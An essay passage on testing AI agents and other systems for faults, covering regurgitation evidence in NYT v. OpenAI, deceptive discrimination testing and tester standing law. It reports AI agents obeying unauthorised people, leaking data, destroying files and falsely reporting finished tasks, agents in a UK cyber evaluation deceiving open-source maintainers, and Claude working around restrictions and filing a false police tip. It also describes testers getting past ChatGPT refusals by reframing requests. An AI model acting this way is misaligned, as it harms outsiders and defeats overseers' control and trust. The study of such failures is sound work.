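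A base rate can also be wrong if records are missing. In July 2026 the publishers, filing jointly as News Plaintiffs (2026), accused OpenAI of deleting or compressing billions of conversations and of replacing millions of the logs they had requested. They asked the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million logs. The loss hardly changes the rate if the missing conversations resembled the surviving ones, but it could change the rate substantially if people who wanted to read articles for free were more likely to delete their chats.

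OpenAI had also added a filter to block regurgitation, so later logs can't show how the product behaved before the change. In March 2026 a judge ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million logs from before the filter, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). PPC Land reports that the experts' first reports identified 68 alleged reproductions in 108 million conversations. The total suggests that these conversations include the earlier logs, in which case regurgitation was very rare before the filter too.

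Judge Stein had not ruled on these arguments by early November 2026, when Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026) described the publishers as still waiting. The ruling may not depend on the rate, because the publishers' motion against OpenAI covers only training, as PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) notes. If a model reproduces several paragraphs of an article that the prompt did not contain, it almost certainly learned them from a copy. One such reply is good evidence of copying, even if it took 10,000 attempts to get, but very poor evidence that readers are using ChatGPT in place of a subscription.

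### How courts in Munich and London handled prompts

Two European rulings of November 2025 show how much depends on what the plaintiff is trying to prove. GEMA, a German music rights organization, sued OpenAI over nine song lyrics. According to Piracy Monitor's *GEMA wins against OpenAI in German music copyright lawsuit*, the Munich court ruled largely in GEMA's favor and held OpenAI responsible for the outputs because the prompts had been simple and the company had chosen the training data and run the models. The court also found that the models contained the lyrics in reproducible form and treated that as copying in itself, according to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI*, which lists the case as pending on appeal. For a claim like that, it matters little whether any ordinary user ever asked for the songs.

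In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, heard in London, the photo agency Getty complained that Stability's image generator, Stable Diffusion, produced pictures bearing something like Getty's watermarks. Getty had obtained these pictures through its own experiments. Stability called this "wilful contrivance", as Mishcon de Reya reports, and argued that real users would try to avoid watermarks. The judge, Smith (2025), had to decide whether each version of Stable Diffusion had shown a watermark to at least one user in the United Kingdom. Getty did not need to prove how often this happened, because Stability had never argued that the problem was too small to matter.

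Posts by ordinary users helped Getty more than its own experiments did. One user had asked for a photo of two girls hugging, and another for a Japanese temple garden. Both got something resembling the Getty watermark, and the judge noted that neither prompt was complicated. But CMS's *Getty Images v Stability AI* reports that the court found infringement only by some early versions of Stability's model. It found none by two later versions, for lack of evidence that a real user in the UK had seen a watermark from them. The judge called the findings "extremely limited". ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Mrs Justice Joanna Smith decision in Getty Images v. Stability AI* (2025) attributes this to Getty's reliance on its own investigation.

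A tester of AI agents can avoid Getty's mistake by looking for a real customer who encountered the fault. Open Communities had such a customer in Elizabeth Richardson. One complaint like hers can't show how often the fault occurs either, but it disproves the claim that only testers see it.

### Adults posing as teenagers

It is hardest to tell whether a test revealed a fault or produced it when testers pose as children. In April 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported on months of test conversations with Meta's chatbots, some from accounts registered to minors. The Journal reported that the chatbots were willing to engage in sexual role-play with these accounts. Meta called the testing manufactured and said that sexual content made up 0.02% of the responses its AI products gave to users under 18 over a 30-day period.

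That figure is a base rate, which makes it a better reply than indignation. But 0.02% is one response in 5,000, and most of the other 4,999 were presumably about things like homework and football. Parents would want to know how often the chatbot went along when a teenager steered the conversation toward sex. The share of all responses can be tiny even if it usually did. Meta also treats persistence as a sign that the test was artificial. That may be fair with adults, but real teenagers persist too, and the safeguard exists to protect the ones who do.

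Researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that investigates online platforms, posed as thirteen-year-olds for *Fake Friend* (2025) and asked ChatGPT about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. When ChatGPT refused, they sometimes got an answer by saying the information was for a presentation or a friend. They also sent 60 prompts through OpenAI's API 20 times each and classed 53% of the 1,200 replies as harmful. OpenAI did not dispute the numbers in its public response and said it was working on how ChatGPT recognizes distress and handles sensitive conversations.

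A fault that appears in 53% of replies is hardly an anomaly, so the entrapment objection fails here. But the researchers chose the 60 prompts because they were risky, so the figure doesn't measure how often a teenager's conversations go wrong. The number of prompts is also small, and if ChatGPT repeated itself as much as the chat websites in Wang and colleagues' study did, the 1,200 replies would provide only as much information as about 84 independent ones. Replies through the API may also differ from what a teenager sees in the app.

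Other companies object that teenagers should not have been on their apps in the first place. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media for families, used teenage test accounts on several AI companion apps in 2025 and advised that nobody under 18 should use them. The makers of two of those apps, Nomi and Replika, replied that their products were for adults only. Whether testers may break such a rule is a separate question from whether their results are realistic. If a false birth date is enough to get in, a real teenager can get in the same way, and the test shows what that teenager would find. The objection is much stronger if the company checks ages properly and the tester used forged documents to get past the check.

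### A study that looked for failures on purpose

In February 2026, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, in *Agents of Chaos*, gave AI agents email accounts, files and a place to exchange messages, and invited twenty researchers to interact with them for two weeks. Some behaved as ordinary users and others tried to break the agents. The study describes eleven cases in which, among other things, agents obeyed people who had no authority over them, disclosed sensitive information and took destructive actions on their own systems. In several cases, an agent reported finishing a task it had not finished.

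Shapira and colleagues ran the agents themselves in an isolated laboratory, so they did not deceive any company or put its customers at risk. They also set aside the software's security advice, which warns against letting untrusted people talk to the agents directly. The software's developers could fairly say that some of the failures came from this setup. A business that followed the advice might not see those failures.

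The researchers wanted to show that serious failures exist, and one clear case is enough for that. They say they did not try to estimate failure rates, so the eleven cases should not be read as a forecast of what an average owner will experience. The cases still matter even though people went looking for them, because an agent with a public email address will hear from strangers, and some of those strangers will also look for failures.

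Some of the problems arose without an attacker. While setting up the agents, the researchers told one to check its email and respond when appropriate. It answered the same messages over and over because nobody had told it when to stop. Any owner might give that instruction, so a company that dismissed the whole study as provocation would miss a fault that its customers could run into on their first day.

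### What testers and companies should disclose

The *Times* and OpenAI spent years arguing over facts that the *Times* could have published with its examples. A tester who reports a fault should give at least the following:

- The number of attempts, including those in which the agent behaved well. "Three harmful replies in 40 conversations" and "three in 40,000" are different findings.
- How the tester chose the examples. A typical failure and the worst of 200 failures can look alike on the page.
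- The prompts, with the whole conversation that led to the reply. Readers can then judge whether a customer might have written them.
- The product, the date, the kind of account, and whether the tester used the app or an API.

The tester should also report the agent's failure rate under ordinary requests and the number of requests tested, or say that nobody has measured it. If the fault is dangerous, there is good reason not to publish the exact prompt. For example, publishing a prompt that opens other people's files would help thieves. The tester can give the exact wording to the company, or to a regulator if the company is likely to conceal the problem, and still publish the number of attempts and a general description.

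Companies that defend themselves by saying a failure is rare should also disclose their evidence. Without it, the claim deserves about as much trust as a tester's single screenshot. In a criminal trial, the prosecution has to prove predisposition, but it would be unfair to put that whole burden on an outside tester, who cannot see the logs. The publishers got OpenAI's conversations only by suing, and this sacrificed some of the user privacy that OpenAI fought to protect. A company can publish counts without handing over anybody's chats. It should say how many conversations it searched, what it counted as a failure, which conversations it had deleted or left out, and how the rate varies among the people most likely to be harmed.

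## Deception and the costs of a test to others

A tester can publish every prompt after a test but has to lie during it. Whether such lies are acceptable depends on what they achieve and whom they burden. Sometimes they burden people who have nothing to do with the business being tested.

### The case for lying to a landlord

The usual defense of deceptive testing goes like this:

1. Businesses that discriminate tend to hide it, so the people they turn away often can't tell.
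2. People who know about a test behave better during it, so an announced test would miss much of the discrimination.
3. The lie does little harm to the business.
4. Exposing discrimination does the public a great deal of good.
5. A small harm is acceptable for the sake of a large public good if no honest method would work as well.
6. So testers may lie about who they are and what they want.

American judges accepted this argument gradually. In May 1971 a Black student named Hamilton asked about an apartment in Laramie, Wyoming, and the owner said it was taken. The next day the owners tentatively offered one to a white law student, and a week later they twice showed one to a white university official. The trial judge accused the university's officials of "framing a law suit." Chief Judge Lewis rejected that criticism on appeal in *Hamilton v. Miller* (1973). He wrote that such conduct "at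 times must be tolerated" because housing discrimination would be very hard to prove without it. Hamilton still lost because the trial judge had believed the owners, who said that Hamilton first asked about an apartment for September and later became aggressive.

Ten years later, in *Richardson v. Howard* (1983), another appeals court was much more favorable to testing. The manager of an apartment complex near Chicago had told a white tester that two apartments were available, then about half an hour later told a Black applicant, Cynthia Richardson, that there were none. The trial judge discounted the tester's testimony partly because she had lied to the manager. On appeal, Judge Cudahy ordered a new trial and called the deception "a relatively small price to pay to defeat racial discrimination." He added that tests help honest landlords by quickly disproving false accusations, and that testers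 may be more careful and dispassionate witnesses than the people who say they were wronged.

An experiment also supports the second step. In *The Tradeoffs of Transparency*, Agan, Cowgill and Gee (2023) had recruiters screen job applicants whose gender was randomly assigned. The researchers told some recruiters they were working for an employer and others they were in an academic study. Recruiters who knew about the study called back fewer men relative to women and were willing to pay men relatively less, so an announced test would have understated the inequality between men and women. This was one experiment on gender, and the effect might be larger or smaller for race.

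The economists Riach and Rich (2004), in *Deceptive Field Experiments of Discrimination*, gave the method its best-known ethical defense. They justified deceiving businesses by arguing that discrimination does serious social harm, that no other technique is as accurate and transparent, and that people in these markets already lie all the time. The third reason weakens their defense. Some landlords lie, but that doesn't entitle a tester to lie to an honest one, and the tester can't know in advance which kind will answer the phone.

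Riach and Rich did not extend their defense to deceiving the testers. Being turned away by thirty employers is unpleasant for a Black tester, and she should have the chance to refuse beforehand, even though researchers may want to hide a study's purpose from testers so that their expectations don't affect the results.

### What employers, landlords and real applicants lose

Research ethics has treated voluntary consent as basic since the Nuremberg Code of 1947, and people cannot consent to a test they don't know about. *Revisiting Ethics in Correspondence Testing* (Zschirnt, 2016) finds that many ethics codes allow exceptions. The British Sociological Association, for example, accepts covert research as a last resort. The paper also cites the argument that hiring is not entirely private, because the law forbids employers to discriminate. The same reasoning applies to landlords and to most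 companies whose AI agents deal with the public.

Not everyone accepted this. In the 1990s Swedish researchers proposed two correspondence tests of employers. Rolf Nygren, a law professor who reviewed the proposals for the national research council's ethics committee, advised against funding them because employers might lose money and their reputations. The tests did not go ahead, and Norwegian researchers, expecting the same answer, didn't apply for funding. Swedish researchers published three tests in 2007, and all of them found discrimination against minority applicants. The refusal had protected employers from a modest risk but left the discrimination unmeasured for about a decade.

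Zschirnt answers worries like Nygren's by saying that researchers publish only totals and never name an employer. A group that wants to hold a particular company to account can't give that answer, because it has to name the company. It must argue instead that a company has no right to a reputation that accurate evidence would damage. That argument depends on the evidence being accurate, so errors are much more serious than in an anonymous survey.

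Tests also waste people's time. Newt Gingrich, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, complained in 1998 that testers made innocent businesses interview candidates who did not want the job. Researchers usually limit the wasted time by sending each company only two or three applications and declining interviews quickly. Even very large studies can take little of each business's time. At one minute per application, Kline and colleagues' study of large employers would have taken about 13 hours per company.

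Real applicants may lose more from a test than the landlord does. The tester in *Richardson* asked the manager to hold an apartment, filled in an application and left a deposit. She never signed a lease, and the apartment stayed off the market for almost two weeks, until the owner received the court papers. Someone who needed a home might have missed it. The court was describing the landlord's burden when it wrote of a "small price", and its opinion does not discuss how the delay might have affected anyone else.

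Repeated tests can also wear down trust. A post on the World Bank's Development Impact blog describes evidence that people deceived in laboratory studies are less likely to come back, and behave differently if they do. *Infrequent Identity Signals and Detection Risks in Audit Correspondence Studies* (2021) warns that businesses may notice a study when they hear from kinds of people who rarely contact them. An employer who starts to suspect unusual applications may ignore real ones too. Telling businesses about a test afterwards is more honest, but it also makes more of them aware that such tests happen. Zschirnt reports that a German team did not tell employers, partly for this reason and partly because doing so might have got individual hiring staff into trouble.

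### What changes when software answers

A false inquiry to a leasing assistant may deceive nobody at first. But if the assistant passes a summary to a manager, the manager will believe that a family wants the apartment. A test that stays inside the chat is easier to defend than the older tests, which always depended on deceiving a human agent. The company still hasn't consented to the test, though it has invited strangers to send its assistant questions.

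The computing bill is usually the smallest burden a test puts on a company. Suppose a tester holds 1,360 conversations, enough to compare two groups of 680, and each conversation costs the company two cents. The bill is about $27. If the assistant refers one conversation in ten to an employee who spends five minutes on it, the staff lose more than eleven hours. A national landlord would hardly notice, but in a two-person office that is most of a working day for each person.

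Testing poses a greater risk to real customers when the agent can take bookings. The manager in *Richardson* held one apartment for one tester, but a script that accepts every viewing it is offered could fill a building's calendar in minutes. Testers in a paired test rarely need to accept a viewing, because the offer is the result they record.

Companies that receive many fake inquiries may also start to require identity documents before they let anyone chat. This would burden real renters, and it might most affect people whose questions look like a tester's, such as those who ask about vouchers.

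The agent may also contact people outside the company. Suppose a tester reports a smell of gas to a building's AI assistant, to see whether it takes some tenants more seriously than others. If the assistant calls the fire department, a crew will come out for nothing while someone else may need it. A tester who thinks of the exchange as typing into a chatbot might not foresee this.

### Privacy questions that read like legal threats

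In 2021 researchers at Princeton and Radboud University, in the Netherlands, studied how websites respond to privacy laws that let people ask what data a company holds about them. They emailed websites under invented names to ask how each handled such requests. Some emails cited a section of California law as requiring an answer within 45 days.

Many recipients ran small sites, some as a hobby, while the California law covered only businesses above a certain size or with a large trade in personal data. These owners saw the emails as the first step toward a lawsuit, and some worried for days or paid for legal advice. The 45-day limit did not apply, because it covers a customer's request for data and the emails only asked about procedures. In December 2021 Jonathan Mayer, the Princeton researcher in charge, apologized, stopped the study and promised to delete the responses.

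The researchers had a serious question, and asking it under false names was a small lie. The harm came from the email's legal language and from a mailing list that included people the law was never meant to cover. Unlike a large company, a hobbyist had no privacy office to handle the email.

Princeton's ethics board had decided that the project was not human subjects research because the questions were about websites. Anyone who tests AI agents could make the same mistake. A tester may sincerely describe the work as a study of software, but the study's messages may still frighten the person who reads them.

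### AI comments in a debating forum

Researchers at the University of Zurich used AI to write more than 1,700 comments on Change My View, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. They ran the experiment from late 2024 to early 2025 without telling the forum's members, although its rules banned undisclosed AI comments. Some comments were written as if by a rape survivor, a trauma counselor or a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some replies, the researchers first used another AI model to guess the recipient's age, sex, ethnicity and politics from old posts.

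In April 2025 the forum's moderators told its members about the experiment, and many were furious. The researchers said that they had checked every comment before posting it, that the experiment would have failed if people had known about it, and that society needs to know how persuasive AI can be. An ethics committee had advised them to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. The university gave the lead researcher a warning, and the team decided not to publish.

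The researchers used AI to study people, and almost every step of the argument for deceiving landlords fails when applied to those people. Nobody suspected the forum's members of hiding anything unlawful. The lies were also serious, because someone who answers a stranger's account of rape may reveal something painful in return. A less intrusive method was available, too. OpenAI had already measured its models' persuasiveness by having them answer posts from the same forum and paying people to judge the replies, without posting anything there.

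The experiment had a real public benefit, since covert AI persuasion is a danger and a test on a live forum is more realistic than one with a panel of judges. But the necessity argument was developed to justify deceiving businesses that owe the public equal treatment and might be breaking the law. It is much weaker when the people deceived have no such duty.

### Decoy children in New Mexico

The New Mexico attorney general's office had a stronger reason to deceive. In 2023 its investigators opened Facebook and Instagram accounts for invented children to see what Meta's platforms would expose them to. The Rio Rancho Observer's *'Not safe spaces for children'* reports that the account of one invented thirteen-year-old, Issa Bee, quickly gained more than 6,700 followers, most of them men between 18 and 40, and that one man offered her $5,000 a week to be his "sugar baby." The state also alleged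 that Meta failed to detect an account for an invented mother who offered her thirteen-year-old daughter for trafficking, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Platforms Connects Children With Predators, New Mexico Says*.

Men who approach children hide it from other adults, so an announced test would have driven them away. The danger was also serious. Three men who contacted the decoys were arrested in May 2024, two of them at a motel where they allegedly expected to meet a twelve-year-old, as Duffy reports in *Jury finds Meta liable in case over child sexual exploitation*.

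A Meta spokesman called the investigation "ethically compromised." The company's lawyers accused the state of using hacked or stolen accounts and photographs of real children who had not consented. The attorney general, Raúl Torrez, dismissed such criticism as a distraction. Engadget's *Meta faces another lawsuit over child safety* reported in 2023 that the investigators used AI-generated profile photos. That report and the lawyers' claim about real photographs could both be true if the investigators used different pictures for different accounts.

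Meta's charge about the photographs is serious if true. A real child whose face attracts thousands of men is exposed to risks that no investigator can fully control, including being recognized by strangers. The need to pose as a child doesn't justify using a real child's photographs, because an invented face would serve the same purpose. Taking over somebody's account without permission would need its own justification. Meta's complaint could be right even though the company had an obvious interest in changing the subject.

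The jury had to decide a different question, which was whether Meta had misled users about safety or exploited children's inexperience. On March 24, 2026, it found Meta liable. The New Mexico Department of Justice counts 75,000 violations at $5,000 each, for a total of $375 million. *New Mexico jury finds Meta violated consumer protection law*, from CBS News, describes the undercover work as central to the case. But jurors also saw Meta's internal messages and heard from former employees, so the verdict doesn't show how much the decoys influenced them. The jury also didn't rule on whether the state had treated everyone fairly.

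A judge heard a second phase without a jury from May 4 to May 22, according to the court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026). In August Judge Bryan Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay another $567 million and to add safeguards for children in New Mexico, including restrictions on AI chatbots. *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026) reports that the order set no deadline for the changes and that Meta said it would appeal. In October another New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion in a separate case about misleading Facebook users on privacy and other matters, which Hendricks (2026) covers in *'No corporation is too powerful'*.

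Apart from those restrictions, little in the decoy case applies to AI agents, because the decoys were on social media and met human strangers whom the platform had failed to keep away. A tester who poses as a child to question a chatbot exposes nobody to such strangers, and has even less reason to use a real child's picture.

### Tests that reached outsiders

In all three cases, a person decided whom to contact. A system under test that can act online may find people the tester never chose.

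From July 25 to 28, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute tested how well AI agents could carry out cyberattacks in purpose-built exercises. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes the institute's account in *Incident Report*. Across 122 attempts at two exercises, the institute found 19 instances in which agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet, some of it aimed at real people and organizations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a stranger's software project, invented a second person to vouch for it and sent the project's maintainers deceptive emails. The attempts failed, and the institute knew of no resulting harm.

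The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they had not broken out of a sealed environment. It had also switched off some of the developers' safeguards. Both choices were meant to help measure what the agents could do, and each may have made sense for that purpose, but together they put outsiders at risk.

In October 2026 Anthropic described similar trouble in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies, and in most cases had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July one version submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. *Fortune* and *The Business Times* covered the episode, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip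 "unacceptable." Anthropic considered the overall impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

Anthropic and the institute have far more staff and technical control than a typical nonprofit. An outside group that uses an AI agent as its tester, or asks a company's agent to carry out a task, should expect more trouble keeping the test contained. It also can't shut down another company's agent if something goes wrong.

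### What a tester owes other people

A tester should be able to justify each falsehood separately. A false name may be essential to a paired test, while a false legal deadline or a real child's photograph is not. Invented details should not lead back to real people. Zschirnt describes British researchers who refused to put real addresses on their fictitious applications because employers sometimes run credit checks.

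The tester should find out who will read the messages before sending hundreds of them. A trial with ten recipients, followed by a phone call to each, would probably have shown the Princeton team that its emails frightened people. Someone outside the project should also review the plan and have the power to stop it, unlike the Zurich team's ethics committee, which could only advise.

The tester should end the test as soon as the answer is clear and before the agent books, buys or reports anything. If a booking goes through by accident, the tester should cancel it at once so that a real customer can have the slot. The number of conversations should depend partly on how many reach an employee and on the size of the business. A tester that is itself software needs technical limits on which sites it can contact, and a person who watches it and can shut it off.

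If the test reaches an outsider, the tester should quickly tell them it was a test, explain what was false and help put it right. The tester may still need to keep the test secret from the company while it continues, but that does not justify leaving an outsider believing a false report. A tester who discovers a real person in danger should go to the police or child protection services immediately, even if this ends the test.

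## Standing: who may sue over a test

A well-run test that catches a company in a lie does not necessarily give the tester a right to sue. U.S. federal courts hear a case only if the plaintiff has standing. The Supreme Court's *Food and Drug Administration v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024) sets out the usual requirements. The plaintiff must have suffered an injury or be likely to suffer one, the defendant must have caused it, and a court must be able to remedy it. The first requirement, called "injury in fact", is the hardest for testers to meet. The injury must be real and must affect the plaintiff personally, so a citizen who is merely angry that a company breaks the law has no standing. A housing tester who never wanted to rent the apartment seems at first to have no more of an injury than that citizen.

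### A right to a truthful answer

Havens Realty owned two apartment complexes in Henrico County, outside Richmond, Virginia. Housing Opportunities Made Equal (HOME), a Richmond nonprofit, sent testers there in 1978. According to their complaint, Havens told the Black tester, Sylvia Coleman, that it had no apartments and told the white tester, R. Kent Willis, that it did. Both testers sued in January 1979, together with HOME and Paul Coles, a Black man who was actually looking for an apartment and had also received a false answer. Coles won at trial. In *Havens Realty Corporation v. Coleman* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court decided whether the others could sue.

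Coleman had standing. The Fair Housing Act forbids telling a person, because of race, that a home is unavailable when it is available. The Court read this as giving everyone a right to truthful information about housing, and Havens would have violated that right by lying to her. She may have expected the lie and had no intention of renting, but that did not matter because she had suffered exactly the injury that Congress wanted to prevent.

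Willis could not sue on that ground because Havens had told him the truth. The Court still allowed both testers to claim that steering had deprived them of the benefits of living in an integrated community. To win, they would have to show that they lived close enough to the complexes for the steering to affect their neighborhoods.

HOME could sue in its own right. It ran a counseling and referral service for people looking for homes, and it alleged that Havens's steering had frustrated this work and forced it to spend money responding. The Court held that if the steering had "perceptibly impaired" the service, "with a consequent drain on the organization's resources", HOME had suffered an injury. For decades many lower courts treated the drain on resources as enough. In recent cases, courts have focused instead on the impaired service, which has made it much harder for groups that run tests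 to sue.

Coleman gained little from the ruling because the Court held that she had filed her claim as a tester too late. The Act then allowed 180 days to file a private lawsuit, and it now allows two years.

### Testers who apply for jobs

Employment law has no similar rule about truthful answers, so courts have had to work out what a tester loses when an employer rejects an application for a job the tester never wanted. In *Fair Employment Council v. BMC Marketing* (1994), a Washington group that had sent Black and white testers with invented credentials to an employment agency alleged that the agency treated the white testers better. The federal appeals court in Washington rejected the Black testers' claims. They could not rely on an 1866 civil rights law that protects the right to make contracts, because they had lied about their qualifications and did not want the jobs. They also could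 not rely on Title VII, the main federal law on job discrimination, because at the time of the tests it did not allow the kind of damages they wanted, and they had not shown that they needed a court order to protect them from the agency in the future.

The appeals court in Chicago was more open to suits by testers in *Kyles v. J.K. Guardian Security Services* (2000). Two Black testers had applied for receptionist jobs at a security firm. The court agreed that they could not sue over a contract they never wanted, but it let them sue under Title VII. Relying on *Havens*, it reasoned that Title VII protects applicants from being sorted by race whether or not they would accept the job.

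The two decisions conflict less than they appear to. Congress expanded damages under Title VII in 1991, after the tests in *BMC*, so that case does not settle whether a tester can now seek damages for past discrimination. Both cases also involved people who presented themselves to an employer. A researcher who sends out résumés for invented applicants, as Bertrand and Mullainathan did, has a weaker claim because the rejected applicants don't exist.

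### Does a false or missing answer have to hurt?

*TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) cast some doubt on whether an injury like Coleman's is enough to sue over. TransUnion, a credit bureau, had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. It sent this information to businesses for 1,853 of them and only kept it on file for the rest. The Supreme Court held that only the 1,853 could sue over its accuracy, because a false label in a file that nobody reads is not a concrete harm. Most of the group also complained that TransUnion had mailed them legally required information in the wrong format. The Court rejected this claim too, because they had not shown that the format harmed them.

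A landlord could argue that a lie had no bad effect on Coleman either, because she didn't need an apartment. But the people who sued TransUnion over its mailings received the information in an awkward form, whereas Havens allegedly gave Coleman false information because she was Black. The Court has not overruled *Havens*, and lower courts have to follow it when the facts match.

Lower courts disagreed on how closely the facts of a case must match those of *Havens*. Deborah Laufer, a Florida woman who uses a wheelchair, looked for hotel websites that lacked information about accessible rooms and sued hundreds of hotels under the Americans with Disabilities Act, without planning to stay at them. Federal appeals courts in Boston, Richmond and Atlanta let her sue. The Boston court considered itself bound by *Havens*, and added that her frustration and humiliation were real effects of the missing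 information. Appeals courts in New York, New Orleans and Denver ruled against testers of hotel websites, mainly because people who don't intend to travel have no use for the information.

In *Acheson Hotels v. Laufer* (2023), the Supreme Court agreed to resolve the disagreement but never did. After a lower court disciplined her lawyer, Laufer dropped her pending cases and promised to file no more. The justices dismissed the case as moot because there was no longer a live dispute, and they set aside the Boston court's decision. Only Justice Thomas said how he would have ruled on standing. He thought Laufer had none because the disability law, unlike the housing law in *Havens*, does not give people a right to information.

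Laufer's claim was also weaker than Coleman's because the hotel showed the same incomplete page to every visitor, while Havens allegedly singled Coleman out and lied to her. A court could therefore accept Coleman's claim and reject Laufer's without contradicting itself.

The two cases also show why the remedy a tester seeks matters. Private plaintiffs can't get damages under the part of the disability law that covers hotels, so there was little left to dispute once the hotel had updated its website and Laufer had dropped her suit. In *Havens*, the parties had agreed that each remaining plaintiff would get $400 if the plaintiffs won, and the Court held that this kept the case from becoming moot. A company that changes its AI agent overnight can argue that a judge has nothing left to order, but that argument doesn't defeat a claim for damages over what the agent said before the change.

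### Groups that spend money to oppose a practice

Groups that organize tests now face a higher barrier to suing than the testers they send. The Louisiana Fair Housing Action Center began testing Azalea Garden, an apartment complex near New Orleans, in 2015. Its first tester asked whether a seven-year-old misdemeanor would count against her. The written policy excluded people with misdemeanors from the past five years, but an employee said hers would matter "[i]f it shows up." Four more testers asked similar questions over the next few years. Staff told them that the automated system would reject an application because of a criminal record and that employees had little say. The group sued, arguing that this unwritten ban harmed Black renters more than white ones.

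The Fifth Circuit's *LA Fair Housing Action v. Azalea Garden* (2023), a decision of the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, ordered the case dismissed. The group had claimed three injuries:

- It had paid for the tests. The judges answered that testing is what the group normally does, so the tests did not disrupt its work. They added that nobody can count the cost of preparing a lawsuit as an injury.
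- It had run education campaigns to counteract the complex's policy. The judges thought this was closer, but the group had staff whose regular job was to run such campaigns.
- It had shifted resources away from an annual conference, landlord training and a search for sponsors. The judges objected that it had not said whether it had canceled, postponed or cut back any of them.

Judge Elrod dissented, pointing out that HOME's complaint in *Havens* had been even vaguer, and that a group that has to neglect its conferences will reach fewer people, much as HOME could counsel fewer. Judge Ho agreed with the majority but proposed a simpler approach, which was to ask whether the group would suffer an injury if it did nothing. He wrote that if somebody punches you, you can sue whether or not you go to the hospital, but going to the hospital to support a stranger who was punched doesn't give you a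 right to sue.

Elrod's comparison of the two complaints is hard to rebut. Oddly, under the majority's rule, a group that tests landlords every week can't count a test as an injury, but a group that had never tested anyone might be able to. Ho avoids this result by asking only what the landlord did to the group, regardless of what the group usually does.

The Supreme Court took a similar approach the following year in *Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine*. Medical associations had sued the Food and Drug Administration for loosening its rules on mifepristone, an abortion drug. They claimed to be injured because they had paid for studies, petitions and public education to oppose the change. The justices unanimously held that an organization "cannot spend its way into standing". They explained that HOME had won because it ran a counseling service, and Havens had interfered with that service by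 giving HOME false information. They compared HOME to a shop that sues a manufacturer for selling it defective goods.

Fair housing groups had relied on the broader reading of *Havens* for years, and two appeals courts have since applied the new, narrower one to them. In the Sixth Circuit's *Fair Housing Center of Metropolitan Detroit v. Singh Senior Living, LLC*, decided in January 2025, a Detroit group accused a senior housing company of refusing to accommodate people who need sign language interpreters and of giving false information about its ability to provide them. The trial judge found that the group had standing because it had spent money on tests and on countering the practices, but ruled for the company on other grounds. The appeals court held that spending alone was no longer enough. It did not decide that the group lacked standing, and sent the case back so that the group could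 collect evidence of interference with its "core business activities", which could include harm from the false information itself.

The Second Circuit was less generous in *Connecticut Fair Housing Center v. CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions* (2026). The Center had spent money investigating CoreLogic's tenant-screening software, helping people it suspected had lost housing because of it, and teaching the public about criminal record checks. A former director testified about the "diversion logs" that recorded this work. The court said that basing standing on this spending was exactly the theory the Supreme Court had rejected. It saw the Center as an advocacy group, not a counseling service like HOME. Five months after oral argument, the Center tried to withdraw its claims, but the judges refused, saying that withdrawal so late in the case would save nobody time or money.

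The distinction between counseling and advocacy seems slight here, since the Center had helped a mother, Carmen Arroyo, whose son had been refused an apartment. But when the judges asked what injury the Center had suffered, its lawyers cited a frustrated mission and diverted resources, and said the evidence they still wanted to present was of the same kind. A group would have a much better case if it could identify particular clients it failed to house because a landlord lied to its counselors.

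The rulings on Azalea Garden and CoreLogic are less damaging to paired testing than they appear, because both involved a rule that screened out people with criminal records whatever their race. No individual tester sued in either case, and neither group claimed that someone had lied to a Black tester and told a white one the truth. If a landlord lies to a Black tester because of her race, she can still sue in her own name, as Coleman did. Suing would end her anonymity, though, and landlords who learned who she was might recognize her next time. The new standing rules are most damaging when a neutral policy has unequal effects, because a paired test can't detect that problem and no tester has received a false answer.

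### When landlord and software firm blame each other

The Connecticut case also matters to anyone who tests an AI agent and then has to choose whom to sue. Arroyo wanted her son Mikhail, who had a severe brain injury, to move into an apartment with her. The property manager, WinnResidential, screened him with CoreLogic's program and turned him down over a pending shoplifting charge. When Arroyo complained to a state agency, WinnResidential answered that it did not know the details because it had trusted CoreLogic's reports. CoreLogic maintained that the landlord had made the decision.

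The trial judge had agreed and held that the Fair Housing Act did not cover CoreLogic. The Second Circuit corrected part of that reasoning, holding that the Act does not exempt any type of defendant, so a software firm can be liable if it directly causes someone to lose housing. But it agreed that CoreLogic had not done so. WinnResidential had decided which offenses counted, how far back to look, which employees could see the full report and whether to accept the applicant. In its report, CoreLogic told the landlord to check the records and apply its own policies.

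Arroyo also relied on the "cat's paw" theory, under which a biased person can be responsible for a decision that someone else formally makes. The judges said the theory applies when the decision-maker exercises no independent judgment. They found that WinnResidential had not merely passed on CoreLogic's policies.

An AI leasing assistant may do more than CoreLogic's program did. If it tells a renter that nothing is available and the renter gives up, no employee of the landlord makes a later decision that could break the causal chain. The landlord may still have chosen the rule that the assistant applied, which would help the software firm. But if the assistant gives worse service to people with Black-sounding names, probably nobody chose that rule, and the fault may lie in the model or the firm's instructions. The landlord then looks less like WinnResidential, which set the criteria itself.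 A manager who calls back only the renters the assistant recommends might also count as passing on someone else's decision, though it is unclear how a theory about biased people would apply to biased software. The Connecticut ruling doesn't resolve these questions, because CoreLogic's program only reported records.

### Testers who expect to be tracked

A California judge has ruled that expecting a violation can defeat a tester's claim, which appears to contradict *Havens*. The plaintiff, Rebeka Rodriguez, ran a search on the car-sales website Autotrader. She alleged that the site had shared her query and identifying details with other companies without her consent, in breach of the California Invasion of Privacy Act. She described herself as a tester who looks for such violations.

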